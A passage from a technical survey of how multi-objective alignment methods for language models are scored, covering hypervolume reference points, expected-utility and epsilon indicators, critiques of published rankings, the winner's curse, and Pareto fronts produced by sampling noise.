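*Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (2023) applies this rule across the fronts of all the methods in a comparison, because the corner is then worse than every point, so no point is excluded, and is not too far from the fronts. For P and Q, the rule puts the corner at (0.07, 0.012), and P scores higher, 0.496 to 0.395.

Under this rule, the result depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose the scores were reward-model averages, which can be negative, and a third method contributed two extreme models at (−0.3, 0.99) and (0.97, −0.3). The corner would move to about (−0.43, −0.43), and Q would score higher than P, 1.48 to 1.41.

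Tang, Liang and Li (2026) had the opposite problem in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems*. On large problems, some of their algorithms fell so far behind the others that a corner near the best front would have given them a score of zero. They instead generated a set of random solutions, took its worst value, and subtracted the usual tenth of the range. *Variable Search Stepsize for Randomized Local Search in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) uses the same procedure. A corner chosen this way stays the same when another method is added to the comparison. It is still a choice, though, and reporting results from several corners would show whether the ranking depends on it.

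### Where hypervolume places a limited number of models

Several methods, including the one by Mukherjee and colleagues, train a small group of models to maximize hypervolume directly. Training then moves the models toward the points that together give the largest hypervolume. In *Theory of the Hypervolume Indicator*, Auger, Bader and colleagues (2009) worked out where those points lie when there are two objectives.

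Sliding one model along the front changes only the rectangle that it alone dominates. The width of this rectangle is the gap in helpfulness to the less helpful neighbor, and its height is the gap in harmlessness to the more helpful neighbor. The rectangle is largest when

harmlessness gap = c × helpfulness gap,

where c is the harmlessness lost per unit of helpfulness gained at that model. On a straight front c is the same everywhere, so the best spacing is even.

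On a curved front the spacing varies. Between two neighbors h apart in helpfulness, the staircase under the models misses a roughly triangular area of ½ch², where c is the harmlessness lost per unit of helpfulness gained. With a fixed number of models, the total missed area is smallest when the density of models per unit of helpfulness is proportional to √c. Where c is four times as large, the models are twice as dense. Auger and colleagues derived this result in the limit of very many models, using an argument that they say is not a complete proof. They then searched numerically for the best placements of 10, 100 and 1,000 points on a standard test problem, and the placements approached the predicted density.

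According to Auger and colleagues, the density of points depends only on the front's slope. This corrected earlier claims by some researchers that hypervolume favors parts of the front that bulge, and by others that it favors the ends. Measured along the curve, the density is proportional to √c/√(1 + c²), which peaks at c = 1, where the front falls at 45 degrees. At c = 4 or c = ¼, it is about 69% of the peak. Auger and colleagues take this to mean that hypervolume emphasizes knees.

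That reading depends on how the axes are scaled. If harmlessness is plotted in percent instead of as a fraction, the front falls at 45 degrees at a different point. The same models still maximize hypervolume, but they look more crowded in a different place. A straight front can also fall at 45 degrees without bending anywhere.

The corner determines whether the best placement includes the two ends of the front. *Hypervolume-Optimal μ-Distributions on Line/Plane-based Pareto Fronts in Three Dimensions* (Shang, Ishibuchi and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact condition for the straight front from (0, 1) to (1, 0). With n models and a corner at (r, r), the best set includes both ends if r ≤ −1/(n − 1). For eleven models the limit is −0.1, which is also the corner that the tenth-of-range rule gives. For five models the limit is −0.25, so if a researcher uses −0.1, the best positions are at helpfulness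 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and neither end is included.

Auger and colleagues show that on some curved fronts, no corner at a finite distance is enough to include an end. This happens when, moving inward from the end, the other objective at first improves at an unlimited rate relative to the loss on the end's best objective, so a model slightly inside the end always adds more hypervolume than one at the end. *Hypervolume-based multiobjective optimization* (2012) shows that where a suitable corner does exist, one slightly worse than the worst value on each objective is enough as the number of models grows.

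With three objectives, even spacing can fail to maximize hypervolume on a straight line too. Shang and colleagues consider a line on which the first two objectives rise together while the third falls, with models at (0, 0, 1), (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1, 0) and the corner at −0.5 on each objective. Moving the middle model to (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) increases the volume that it alone dominates from 0.375 to 0.384, because hypervolume in effect counts the shared direction twice. If an alignment team scored helpfulness with two reward models that always agreed and harmlessness with one, maximizing hypervolume would move its middle model toward the helpful end.

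### Rescaling the scores

Like the product rule, hypervolume gives the same ranking after a linear change of units, provided that the corner moves to match.

A nonlinear change of scale can reverse the ranking. Suppose the safety team again measures harmlessness as minus the natural logarithm of the harmful rate. A model that answers every dangerous request harmfully still scores zero, so the corner stays at (0, 0). P now scores 1.065 and Q scores 1.096, so Q is ahead. Q's most harmless model has a harmful rate of 2%, against 20% for P's, and this tenfold reduction is a large gain on the logarithmic scale but a gain of only 0.18 on the original one.

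### Hypervolume as an average over preferences

Hypervolume seems to involve no preferences, since nobody supplies weights. An identity shows otherwise. Zhang and Golovin (2020), in *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization*, proved that

HV = C × average over λ of [ max over x of minᵢ (Jᵢ(x) − rᵢ)/λᵢ ]ᵏ.

Here k is the number of objectives and x ranges over the models in the set. λ is a random direction, a list of non-negative numbers whose squares sum to one, with all directions equally likely. Negative gains count as zero. The constant C depends only on k and equals π/4 for two objectives.

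Suppose a ray leaves the corner in the direction λ. Dividing a model's gain on each objective by the matching part of λ gives two ratios, and the smaller one is the distance the ray travels before it leaves that model's rectangle. The largest of these distances across the models is how far the ray travels before it leaves the region that the whole set dominates. Squaring this largest distance and averaging over all directions gives the region's area, up to the constant. *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (2024) describes this as integration in polar coordinates.

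In the direction (0.6, 0.8) from (0, 0), for example, P's middle model has ratios of 0.65/0.6 = 1.08 and 0.70/0.8 = 0.875. The smaller is 0.875, and neither of P's other models does better. Q's best is 0.8125, from its own middle model, so P scores higher in this direction.

Each direction can represent a decision maker who wants gains on the two objectives in a certain proportion and judges a model by whichever gain is smallest relative to that proportion. This is close to the Chebyshev rule. Scoring a set of models by hypervolume amounts to assuming that such people are spread evenly over all directions from the corner and that each gets their favorite model from the set.

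A researcher who moves the corner changes this population, and therefore whose preferences count. From (0, 0), Q is better than P in 20% of directions. From (−1, −1), Q is better in 72% of them, because many more of the rays run toward Q's extreme models.

Tu and colleagues place hypervolume in a broad family of scores. Each score takes a collection of scalarizations, finds the best model in the set for each one, and averages the results. Hypervolume comes from one choice of scalarization and one distribution over directions. A researcher who knows something about users can choose a different scalarization or distribution.

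### Expected utility and worst-case loss

Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015), in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, proposed two scores based on what users would get from a set. They were writing about multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to pursue several goals. One of their scores is expected utility:

EU(S) = average over u of max over x of u(J(x)),

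where u is a user's utility function and the average follows a stated distribution of users. It measures how well the average user does when each can pick their favorite model. In the simplest version, u is a weighted sum and all preference vectors are equally likely.

Under that version, P scores 0.715 and Q scores 0.763. Q scores higher because many of these users care almost entirely about one objective. If the weight on helpfulness is instead spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, P scores 0.681 and Q scores 0.649. The ranking depends on the assumed users, as it did with hypervolume, but here the assumption is explicit, so readers can dispute it.

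Expected utility with weighted sums needs no reference point. Adding a constant to every harmlessness score changes both sets' expected utility by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Multiplying those scores by ten can change the ranking, because harmlessness then counts ten times as much in each weighted sum. Rescaling an axis doesn't change the hypervolume ranking, but that ranking can depend on the choice of reference point.

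The other score, maximal utility loss, measures how much the worst-served user loses by choosing from this set instead of from the full front. The full front is usually unknown, so Hayes and colleagues suggest replacing it with the best models from all the methods in the comparison. With P and Q combined as the reference and weighted sums as utilities, the largest loss is 0.20 for P and 0.053 for Q. The user who loses most under P cares only about helpfulness.

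*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) scores a set by the share of weightings for which it gives less than 90% of a baseline's utility. This score is a middle ground between the average and the worst case. P gives less than 90% of Q's utility on 37% of weightings, while Q gives at least 90% of P's utility on all of them.

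Bonin and colleagues also compute expected utility slightly differently. They use the result that a system delivers when it receives a given preference vector, whereas Zintgraf and colleagues assume that the user picks the best model in the set. The two versions can differ for a language model that takes preference weights in the prompt. If asking for 70% helpfulness produces worse answers than asking for 50%, even for a user who wants 70%, only Bonin and colleagues' version would reflect the failure.

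### Distance and spacing

The epsilon indicator measures a set's largest shortfall from a reference front. It is the smallest number ε such that, for every point on the reference front, the set has a model at most ε lower on every objective. Against the combined front, ε is 0.20 for P and 0.15 for Q. If a user's utility is a weighted sum of the objectives, with preference weights that sum to one, the user loses at most ε of utility by choosing from the set instead of the reference front.

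The indicator can also compare two sets directly. P's scores would have to rise by 0.20 for P to cover everything in Q, and Q's would have to rise by 0.15 for Q to cover everything in P. Both numbers are positive, so neither set dominates the other, which we couldn't tell from their hypervolumes.

Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022) object in *Pareto Conditioned Networks* that ε is very pessimistic, because a set that matches the front almost everywhere still scores badly if it misses one point. They add a version that averages the shortfalls over the front, which gives 0.076 for P and 0.070 for Q. A related score, the average straight-line distance from each point on the reference front to the nearest model, gives a much wider margin, with 0.177 for P and 0.086 for Q. Straight-line distance also includes differences where the model is better than the front point. P's model at (0.50, 0.80),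 for example, is 0.35 more helpful than the front point at (0.15, 0.98), and that advantage increases the distance.

Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen (2018), in *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point*, prefer to score a set by its approximation ratio. A set has a ratio of 1.25 if multiplying its scores by 1.25 would cover the whole front. They argue that this ratio can be compared between problems, whereas a volume does not show how close a set is to the front. But they also found that, on straight fronts and one family of curved ones, the set with the largest hypervolume has the best possible ratio among sets that include the ends of the front, provided it must include them too.

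Sparsity measures the gaps between neighboring models. It adds the squared gaps on every objective and divides by the number of models minus one, so a lower score means a denser set. P scores 0.033 and Q scores 0.368. Sparsity doesn't measure how good the models are. If all three models in P became 0.3 worse on both objectives, P's sparsity would stay the same, and three nearly identical bad models would score close to zero. Sparsity is therefore useful only alongside a score that measures quality.

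| Score | What it measures | P | Q | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Area dominated | 0.560 | 0.4745 | P |
| Hypervolume from (−1, −1) | Area dominated | 3.110 | 3.4045 | Q |
| Expected utility, all weights | Average user's result | 0.715 | 0.763 | Q |
| Expected utility, weights 0.3 to 0.7 | Average user's result | 0.681 | 0.649 | P |
| Maximal utility loss | Worst-served user's loss | 0.200 | 0.053 | Q |
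| Epsilon indicator | Largest shortfall from the front | 0.200 | 0.150 | Q |
| Mean epsilon | Average shortfall from the front | 0.076 | 0.070 | Q |
| Straight-line distance | Average distance from the front | 0.177 | 0.086 | Q |
| Sparsity | Gaps between models | 0.033 | 0.368 | P |

### Should scores depend on users' utility?

Hayes and colleagues argue that researchers should judge sets of models by what users gain from them. Hypervolume isn't measured in units users value, so nobody can tell whether an increase of 0.05 is worthwhile. A new model close to existing ones adds little hypervolume even if it is exactly what a user needs. And if users' preferences are weighted sums, models in the hollows of a front can increase hypervolume even though none of those users would choose them. Where utility can be measured, for instance as revenue, Hayes and colleagues would compare sets directly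 by utility.

Defenders of hypervolume reply that preferences are often unavailable. Mukherjee and colleagues make this case for language models, so they aim for a diverse set of models, which hypervolume rewards. Hypervolume also gives a stronger guarantee about dominated sets. Researchers usually estimate an average over preferences from a finite list of weights. *R2 v2* (2024), which studies a score of this kind, notes that at most one model per weight can then affect the result. Such a score never ranks a dominated set above the set that dominates it, but it may rank the two equally.

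Deleting the middle model from the earlier hollow front, which has models at (9, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 9), reduces the hypervolume measured from (0, 0) from 41 to 32. Expected utility with weighted sums does not change, even though the middle model is the only one that meets a floor of 4 on both objectives. The weighted sum causes this problem, since the definition of expected utility allows any utility function, including one with a floor. The function for expected utility in MORL-Baselines' *Performance indicators*, part of a software toolkit for multi-objective reinforcement learning, uses a weighted sum by default, and researchers may never change it.

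The identity weakens the claim that hypervolume avoids assuming preferences. Researchers who use hypervolume don't have to state a distribution of users, but the corner and the scale of each score still determine one. Guerreiro and colleagues advise researchers to learn what an indicator favors before choosing it. Hypervolume remains a reasonable check on whether a method's results have worsened across the whole front. A claim that one method serves users better than another is easier to defend with a stated distribution, especially if the ranking holds when the distribution changes.

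Both kinds of score assume that each user receives the model that suits them best. Hayes and colleagues recommend expected utility for cases where many models from the set will be in use, over time or among different users. If a developer instead releases one model to everyone, and all preference vectors are equally likely, the average user's utility is the mean of that model's two scores. The middle model is the best on this measure in both sets, at 0.675 in P and 0.625 in Q. P therefore contains the better model for a single release, although Q has the higher expected utility as a set, at 0.763 to 0.715.

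## Experiments that rank alignment methods by their fronts

Papers that propose a way to align language models with several objectives often include a table of front scores with the new method at the top. How much such a table proves depends on the score, the corner, the number of points, and how well the experimenters trained the rival methods.

### Five methods under several scores

Lee and colleagues report more scores than most. Their method, MAESTRO, trains one model that takes preference weights in the prompt, and shifts training toward the weightings that the model currently serves worst. Their tables of front scores compare it with four others:

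- Rewarded Soups is the merging method of Rame and colleagues.
- Bone Soups also merges specialists, but trains each one on a mixture of the rewards.
- Rewards-in-Context trains one model on prompts that state target reward scores.
- Panacea feeds the preference weights into small layers added to the model.

Lee and colleagues include a fifth competing method, which trains a separate model for each weighting, in their plots and figures for computing resources, but not in these tables. All the methods start from Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. The results cover five random seeds, which determine the random elements of a run, such as the order of the training data.

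They measure hypervolume from a corner set by the tenth-of-range rule. They also give each method eleven preference vectors in turn and compute the weighted reward of the answers it produces for each. The average of these eleven rewards is a form of expected utility that, like Bonin and colleagues' version, is based on the answers the method produces when given each preference. The lowest of the eleven is the method's score on the preference it serves worst.

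On BeaverTails, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives, MAESTRO ranks first on every score. Its hypervolume is 10.590, compared with 9.475 for Bone Soups, which is second. The difference is about five times MAESTRO's standard deviation across seeds, so luck in training is unlikely to explain it. The order of the lower-ranked methods depends on the score. Panacea, for example, is fourth on hypervolume, last on average reward and third on lowest reward.

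On the summarization task, where the objectives are summary quality and faithfulness to the source, even the top-ranked method depends on which score is used. The last column of this table is the published lowest reward plus the published gap between the lowest and highest rewards.

| Method | Hypervolume (± standard deviation) | Average reward | Lowest reward | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
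| MAESTRO | 1.478 ± 0.111 | 0.604 | −0.282 | 1.871 |
| Bone Soups | 1.470 ± 0.026 | 0.645 | −0.184 | 2.072 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.321 ± 0.035 | 0.331 | −0.244 | 1.080 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.923 ± 0.024 | 0.329 | −0.274 | 1.684 |
| Panacea | 0.790 ± 0.019 | 0.670 | −0.618 | 2.521 |

MAESTRO has the largest hypervolume, Panacea has the highest average, and Bone Soups has the best result for its worst-served preference. Panacea ranks last on the other two scores.

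The last column suggests how Panacea can rank both first and last. Suppose a method ignored the preference vector and always produced the same model, which scored 2.5 on one objective and −0.6 on the other. Its weighted reward would range from −0.6 to 2.5 as the weights changed, and would average 0.95. That would be the highest average in the table, although a user who cared only about the second objective would get a poor model. Its hypervolume would be small, because a single point near the bottom of one scale covers only a thin rectangle. Panacea's results are less extreme but follow the same pattern, with the highest best result and the lowest worst one. Lee and colleagues also average the two rewards on their original scales, so an objective with larger numbers counts for more.

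MAESTRO's hypervolume is 0.008 higher than Bone Soups', but its standard deviation is 0.111, so another five seeds could easily reverse the order. Lee and colleagues write that MAESTRO has the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives in their tables. That is numerically correct, but on this pair the result is a tie. Bone Soups leads on the lowest reward by 0.098, which is more than three times the larger standard deviation.

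The rankings in such tables also depend on how the experimenters set up each method. Lee and colleagues found that the Bone Soups front collapsed when they used the setting recommended in its original paper, so they used another. They wrote their own version of Panacea because they had no code that would run in their setup. MO-ODPO produced only a collapsed front for them, although its inventors had reported a wide one with a larger model and more training. Lee and colleagues attributed this to their own setup and left the method out of the tables, where it might otherwise have ranked last.

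### Two papers with opposite orders

Gu and colleagues tested two of the same methods. Their method, ParetoHqD, trains a separate model for each preference vector in two stages. The first stage uses about a hundred answers with reward scores near the front, and the second uses answers generated by the models from the first stage. They used HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with an assistant that people rated for helpfulness and harmlessness.

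| Method | Hypervolume in Gu and colleagues (HH-RLHF) | Hypervolume in Lee and colleagues (BeaverTails) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.6325 | 6.603 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.3605 | 8.790 |

Rewards-in-Context leads by 75% in one paper and Rewarded Soups leads by 33% in the other. The difference in order needs explaining, but the sizes of the leads aren't meaningful here because Gu and colleagues normalized the rewards before scoring.

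Both teams started from Llama 2 7B, used the same two GPT-2 reward models, limited answers to 128 tokens and gave each of these two methods eleven preference vectors. Normalizing the rewards could not by itself have reversed the ranking if the normalization was linear and was also applied to the corner.

The prompts differed. Lee and colleagues describe the BeaverTails prompts as harmful, so refusing is the right response, whereas HH-RLHF also contains many innocent questions. The corners may have differed too. Lee and colleagues state their rule for choosing the corner, but Gu and colleagues don't report which corner they used for their scores.

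Training effort is another possible explanation. Gu and colleagues used 924 GPU hours for Rewarded Soups and 132 for Rewards-in-Context, a ratio of seven to one. Lee and colleagues used about 19 and 20 GPU hours, respectively. Faster chips and a smaller training set can explain the lower totals, but the ratio also changed, so at least one method had a very different training schedule in the two papers.

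The corner is probably not the whole explanation. On BeaverTails, Rewarded Soups also leads on average reward (0.976 to 0.828) and lowest reward (0.293 to 0.024), neither of which uses a corner. The order also reverses within Lee and colleagues' own results. On summarization, Rewards-in-Context has the larger hypervolume (1.321 to 0.923), and the difference is more than ten times either standard deviation. Lee and colleagues used the same rule for the corner in both cases, so the task alone can change which method leads.

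The two papers tested different things, so both tables could be right, and a reader cannot tell how much of the reversal came from the prompts, the corner or the training. Lee and colleagues trained models on HH-RLHF, but they published those fronts as plots without hypervolumes. Running both teams' versions on the same prompts and scoring them from one corner would settle the question. Even then, hypervolume would cover only what the reward models measure. Gu and colleagues found that over 30% of the answers from each of these two methods were repetitive or extremely short.

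Researchers use such rankings to decide what to test. Mukherjee and colleagues compared their method with Rewards-in-Context but not with Rewarded Soups, because Rewarded Soups had done worse than Rewards-in-Context in earlier work. The BeaverTails result undermines this reasoning, since it shows that a method that beats Rewards-in-Context may still lose to Rewarded Soups.

### What counts as a point

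Lee and colleagues plot one point for each preference vector, averaged over all the test prompts. Mukherjee and colleagues instead follow the procedure from the Rewards-in-Context paper. They group 200 prompts into clusters by similarity and run each of their five policies (versions of the model, each intended for a different balance of objectives) on each cluster. Each policy-cluster pair gives one point, and the front consists of the points that no other point dominates.

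Building a front this way selects prompts as well as policies. An invented example with two equally large clusters shows this. Scores again run from 0 to 10, with helpfulness listed first.

| Policy | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Average over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 3) | (4, 8) | (6.5, 5.5) |
| B | (7, 6) | (7, 6) | (7, 6) |

B is better than A on both objectives over the whole set of prompts, but the procedure ranks A higher because A's two clusters form a front with a hypervolume of 47, measured from (0, 0), while B's single distinct point has a hypervolume of 42. The points on A's front come from one fixed policy that behaves differently on different prompts. Since a developer cannot choose what users ask, the developer cannot adjust the trade-off that the front appears to offer.

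Clusters also contain fewer prompts than the whole test set, so their averages are noisier, and a front favors the averages that are high by chance. This effect grows with the number of pairs. Mukherjee and colleagues report that eight policies gave a clearly better front than four. Some of that improvement may be real, since more policies can cover more balances between objectives, but eight policies also supply twice as many points from which the front is selected.

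Mukherjee and colleagues rank methods by dominance instead of hypervolume. They count a win when some point on one method's front dominates each point on the other's. They compared their method with two rivals on four sets of objectives, using three trained versions of the model for each. By a count of the wins they describe, their method won 16 of 24 pairwise comparisons. A dominance win is stronger evidence than a higher hypervolume because it does not depend on the choice of corner. But these fronts consist of policy-and-cluster pairs, so a win need not hold between the policies' averages over all prompts.

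Unequal numbers of points cause a simpler problem. Gu and colleagues used eleven preference vectors for most methods but only five for two of them, because those two need a compute-intensive training run for every vector. The 10% gain from extra points in the earlier straight-front example could matter in closer comparisons, but it is too small to explain ParetoHqD's 48% lead over MODPO, the stronger of the two methods with five vectors. The weaker one, which trains a separate model for each weighting, scored 0.3777 with five points, higher than Rewarded Soups' 0.3605 with eleven.

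### Corners in two recent papers

*APEX* (2026) shows how much a headline figure can depend on the corner. The task is image generation with four objectives: correct spelling of text in the image, predicted human preference, technical quality and aesthetic appeal. The method changes the objectives' weights during training, while the baseline keeps them equal. The main comparison uses one final model from each method and sets the corner at the original model's scores, so the hypervolume is just the product of the four gains over the original model.

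By that measure, APEX scores 10.9 times as high as the baseline, though neither model dominates the other because the baseline spells text correctly more often (0.88 to 0.83). The ratio is large because it is the product of four ratios, 0.83, 1.46, 2.06 and 4.42, each comparing APEX's gain with the baseline's. The last comes from aesthetic scores of 5.92 for APEX and 5.51 for the baseline, on a scale taken to run to 10. The original model scored 5.39, so the baseline gained only 0.12. If the baseline had scored 5.56, the overall ratio would have been 7.7. The results come from single runs, so they don't show whether a difference of 0.05 is within the usual variation.

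A second comparison uses ten checkpoints from each method's training and places the corner at lower scores from early in training. APEX then has a 3.2-fold advantage. This comparison changes both the points and the corner, but *APEX* reports the scores of its final models, so a reader can measure the same models from both corners. The table gives each model's hypervolume as a percentage of APEX's.

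| Model | Corner at the original model | Corner at early-training scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on text spelling | 0% | 22% |
| Trained only on human preference | 25% | 74% |
| Equal fixed weights | 9% | 43% |
| APEX | 100% | 100% |

The order stays the same, but APEX's advantage over the equal-weight baseline shrinks from 10.9 times to 2.3 times. The model trained only on spelling scores zero from the nearer corner because it is slightly worse than the original on two objectives. Its drop in technical quality, from 4.07 to 4.06, would have been enough on its own to make the score zero.

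*APEX* explains both choices. The original model is an intuitive baseline for gains from training, and the early-training corner keeps large initial improvements from inflating the later ones. Both reasons are sensible, but "10.9 times the hypervolume" is measured from one corner and doesn't mean that the images are eleven times better.

In *UniARM*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged and steer it with a separate reward model that scores each possible next token. They tested several methods on 1,500 questions from a safety dataset, with eleven preference vectors each. The methods included GenARM and PARM, which also steer an unchanged model, and MOD, the decoding method of Shi and colleagues.

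| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted reward |
|---|---|---|
| UniARM | 129.16 | 3.58 |
| PARM | 108.95 | 2.75 |
| GenARM | 97.68 | 1.78 |
| MOD | 88.73 | 2.36 |
| Rewarded Soups | 68.54 | 1.61 |

Both scores put the same two methods at the top, but they rank GenARM and MOD in opposite orders. GenARM's hypervolume is 10% larger, while MOD's average reward is 33% higher. GenARM's models cover more of the score space, but a user who asks for a particular balance gets a better result from MOD on average.

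Xie and colleagues define hypervolume relative to a reference point z, but their definition doesn't specify its value. Their printed formula also places z above the points, which is the convention for quantities to be minimized. With rewards, better models would have a smaller hypervolume under this formula, so the software presumably reverses the signs. Without the value of z, readers can't tell how much of UniARM's 18.5% lead over PARM is due to the choice of z.

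The 30.2% lead in average reward has a similar weakness, even though the average uses no corner, because reward scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every reward would not change how any two answers compare, but it would raise the averages to 13.58 and 12.75 and reduce the lead to 6.5%. The difference between the averages would still be 0.83.

The scales of the two scores also affect this average. In one published example, a question about vandalizing a classroom, UniARM's harmlessness score rose from −44 to 17 as the helpfulness weight fell from 1 to 0.2, while its helpfulness score fell from 14 to 2. If the averages over all questions vary in similar proportion, a method can raise its overall score far more by improving harmlessness than by improving helpfulness.

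### Training for hypervolume

HaM, the method of Mukherjee and colleagues, trains its policies together to maximize their hypervolume. The policies share most of the network and each has its own final layer, so together they are about the size of a single model.

Training uses a fixed collection of prompts and answers, with each answer's reward on objective j rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For each policy k and objective j, they compute

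L_j(k) = average of r_j × log p_k,

where r_j is the answer's reward and p_k is the probability that the policy gives to that answer. Raising L_j makes answers with a high reward on objective j more likely. Since the logarithm of a probability is never positive, they convert the result to a score between 0 and 1:

S_j(k) = max(0, 1 + L_j(k)/z),

where z is a positive number that the developer chooses. The hypervolume of the policies' scores, measured from (0, 0), is what training increases.

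Suppose the policies score (0.8, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.7). Their rectangles have areas of 0.24 and 0.28 and overlap by 0.12, so the hypervolume is 0.40. Two identical policies at (0.6, 0.5) would have a hypervolume of 0.30, because the second adds no area. Maximizing hypervolume therefore keeps the policies' scores apart.

The developer still has to place the corner by choosing z. A score of zero corresponds to L_j = −z, so a larger z moves the corner farther from the policies and gives extreme policies more weight.

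Computing the objective on the whole collection at every step would be slow, so training uses small random batches. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, with J objectives, K policies and a batch of B answers, the error in the hypervolume is at most

JK √(ln(JK/δ) / (2B))

with probability at least 1 − δ. In their main experiments J was 2, K was 5 and B was 8. With δ at 0.05, the bound is about 5.8, while the hypervolume itself cannot exceed 1. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 would take a batch of about 26,500 answers. A worst-case bound can be far larger than the typical error, and training may work well with small batches. But the evidence that it does has to come from the experiments.

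The most direct test compares HaM with a baseline that maximizes a weighted sum of the same scores, with one model for each of five weightings. HaM's front dominated the baseline's in 8 of 12 comparisons. This supports the method, but the fronts are built from pairs of policies and clusters. Also, the hypervolume in training measures how probable the policies make existing answers, whereas the plotted scores are rewards for new answers the policies write. Mukherjee and colleagues report no hypervolume for the new answers, so their results do not show how closely the two measures are correlated.

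### What a reader needs in order to trust a ranking

The five papers differ widely in how much a reader can check.

| Paper | Corner | Variation between runs | Points per method | Scores of individual models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Rule stated | Five seeds | 11 | Plotted |
| Gu and colleagues | Not given with the scores | Not given | 5 or 11 | Plotted |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Ranked by dominance, so none needed | Not given | 5 policies on each cluster | Plotted |
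| *APEX* | Exact values | Single runs | 1, or 10 checkpoints | Printed |
| Xie and colleagues | Symbol without a value | Not given | 11 | Plotted |

The entries are for the main comparisons with two objectives, except for *APEX*, which has four.

The most useful thing a paper can publish is its raw points, which are the average scores of every model on every objective for every seed. Readers can then move the corner, as with *APEX*, or score two papers' results together from a common corner if the prompts and reward models match. A stated rule for the corner is less useful, because the tenth-of-range rule gives a different corner whenever the set of methods changes.

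Each point should average over the same full set of prompts, and every method should have the same number of points. If one method takes too much compute to run eleven times, a fair comparison also scores the others on the same five preference vectors. Experiments need several seeds to distinguish a lead like MAESTRO's on BeaverTails from a tie like the one on summarization. Varying the seed measures only the randomness in training, not how results would change with other prompts or reward models.

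A second score is worth reporting if it can rank methods differently from hypervolume. The average weighted reward can do so because it includes the model produced for every preference vector, even the dominated models that hypervolume ignores. The lowest weighted reward shows when a method does well on most preferences but badly on one. The epsilon indicator, calculated in both directions, shows whether one front dominates the other, in which case the choice of hypervolume's reference point matters much less.

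A developer with a harmlessness floor could apply it directly to the raw points and skip all of these scores.

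## Sampling noise: statistical theory and tests

Each point on a measured front is an average over a limited number of prompts, and a different set of prompts would have put it somewhere else. Assume that the scorer is right on average, so that this random error would disappear with unlimited prompts. (Errors that persist with unlimited data are a separate problem.) The standard error gives the typical size of the random error. For a score that is a share of prompts, with a true value of p, it is

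SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of prompts. A model that handles 90% of dangerous requests safely has a standard error of 0.021 on 200 prompts, so its measured score will usually fall between 0.86 and 0.94. Halving the error takes four times as many prompts.

A model's measured score is right on average if the developer chose the model before the test, but it is probably too high if the developer chose the model because of that score.

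### The winner's curse

The best-looking of several noisy estimates tends to overstate the true value. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) note in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* that management researchers found the same effect and called it post-decision surprise. Arbuzov (2026) points out in *Decision System Engineering* that when all the candidates are equally good, the one with the highest score is the one with the largest upward error.

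Suppose K equally good candidates have independent errors that follow a normal distribution. The top score then exceeds the truth by m_K standard errors on average, where m_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables. It is 1.16 for five candidates, 1.59 for eleven and 2.25 for fifty. If the candidates really differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine, and the average overstatement falls to

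m_K × SE × √(1 − λ).

The reliability λ is the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from true differences. With eleven candidates and a reliability of one half, the winner's score is too high by 1.12 standard errors.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in systems that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its current instruction. The system scored them on the same small selection set and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 questions that were never used for selection. With 16 questions in the selection set, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on the 600 questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. On one task, sorting bank customers' queries by topic,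 the systems with 16 questions gained an average of 12.5 points on the selection set, while their accuracy on the 600 questions fell by 0.6 points, a change small enough to be chance.

The same thing happened with GEPA, a published program for improving prompts. Hu and Tang started it from its own best result on each of two tasks and gave it 16 questions for selection. It reported gains of 25.0 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

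### Fronts made by chance

Those systems had a single objective. With two objectives, noise alone can make one point look like a front of several. Suppose a developer trains eleven policies with eleven different preference vectors, but the training has no effect, so all the policies behave identically. The true front is a single point, but if the errors on the two objectives are independent, the measured front has about three points on average.

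To see why, list the policies from the highest measured helpfulness to the lowest. The first is always on the front. The second is on the front only if its harmlessness score beats the first one's, which has a probability of 1/2. The kth policy needs the highest harmlessness score among the first k, which has a probability of 1/k because the policies are identical and any of the k is equally likely to lead. The expected number of undominated policies is therefore

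1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11 = 3.02.

Díaz and Golin (2018) give this result for any two independent distributions in *Smoothed Analysis of the Expected Number of Maximal Points in Two Dimensions*, so it does not depend on errors being normal. The same policy would lead on both objectives, reducing the front to one point, only one time in eleven. *The Pareto Secretary Problem* (2026), which studies how to pick an undominated candidate from a sequence, also notes that the expected front grows with the number of candidates. The growth is slow, and fifty identical policies would give a front of 4.5 points on average.

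Assuming independent errors is reasonable if the developer tests helpfulness and harmlessness on separate prompts, but in many alignment papers both scores come from the same answers. A policy that happens to refuse more often during such a test scores higher on harmlessness and lower on helpfulness. Errors in opposite directions make one policy less likely to dominate another. If every error that raised one score lowered the other, all eleven policies would be on the front.

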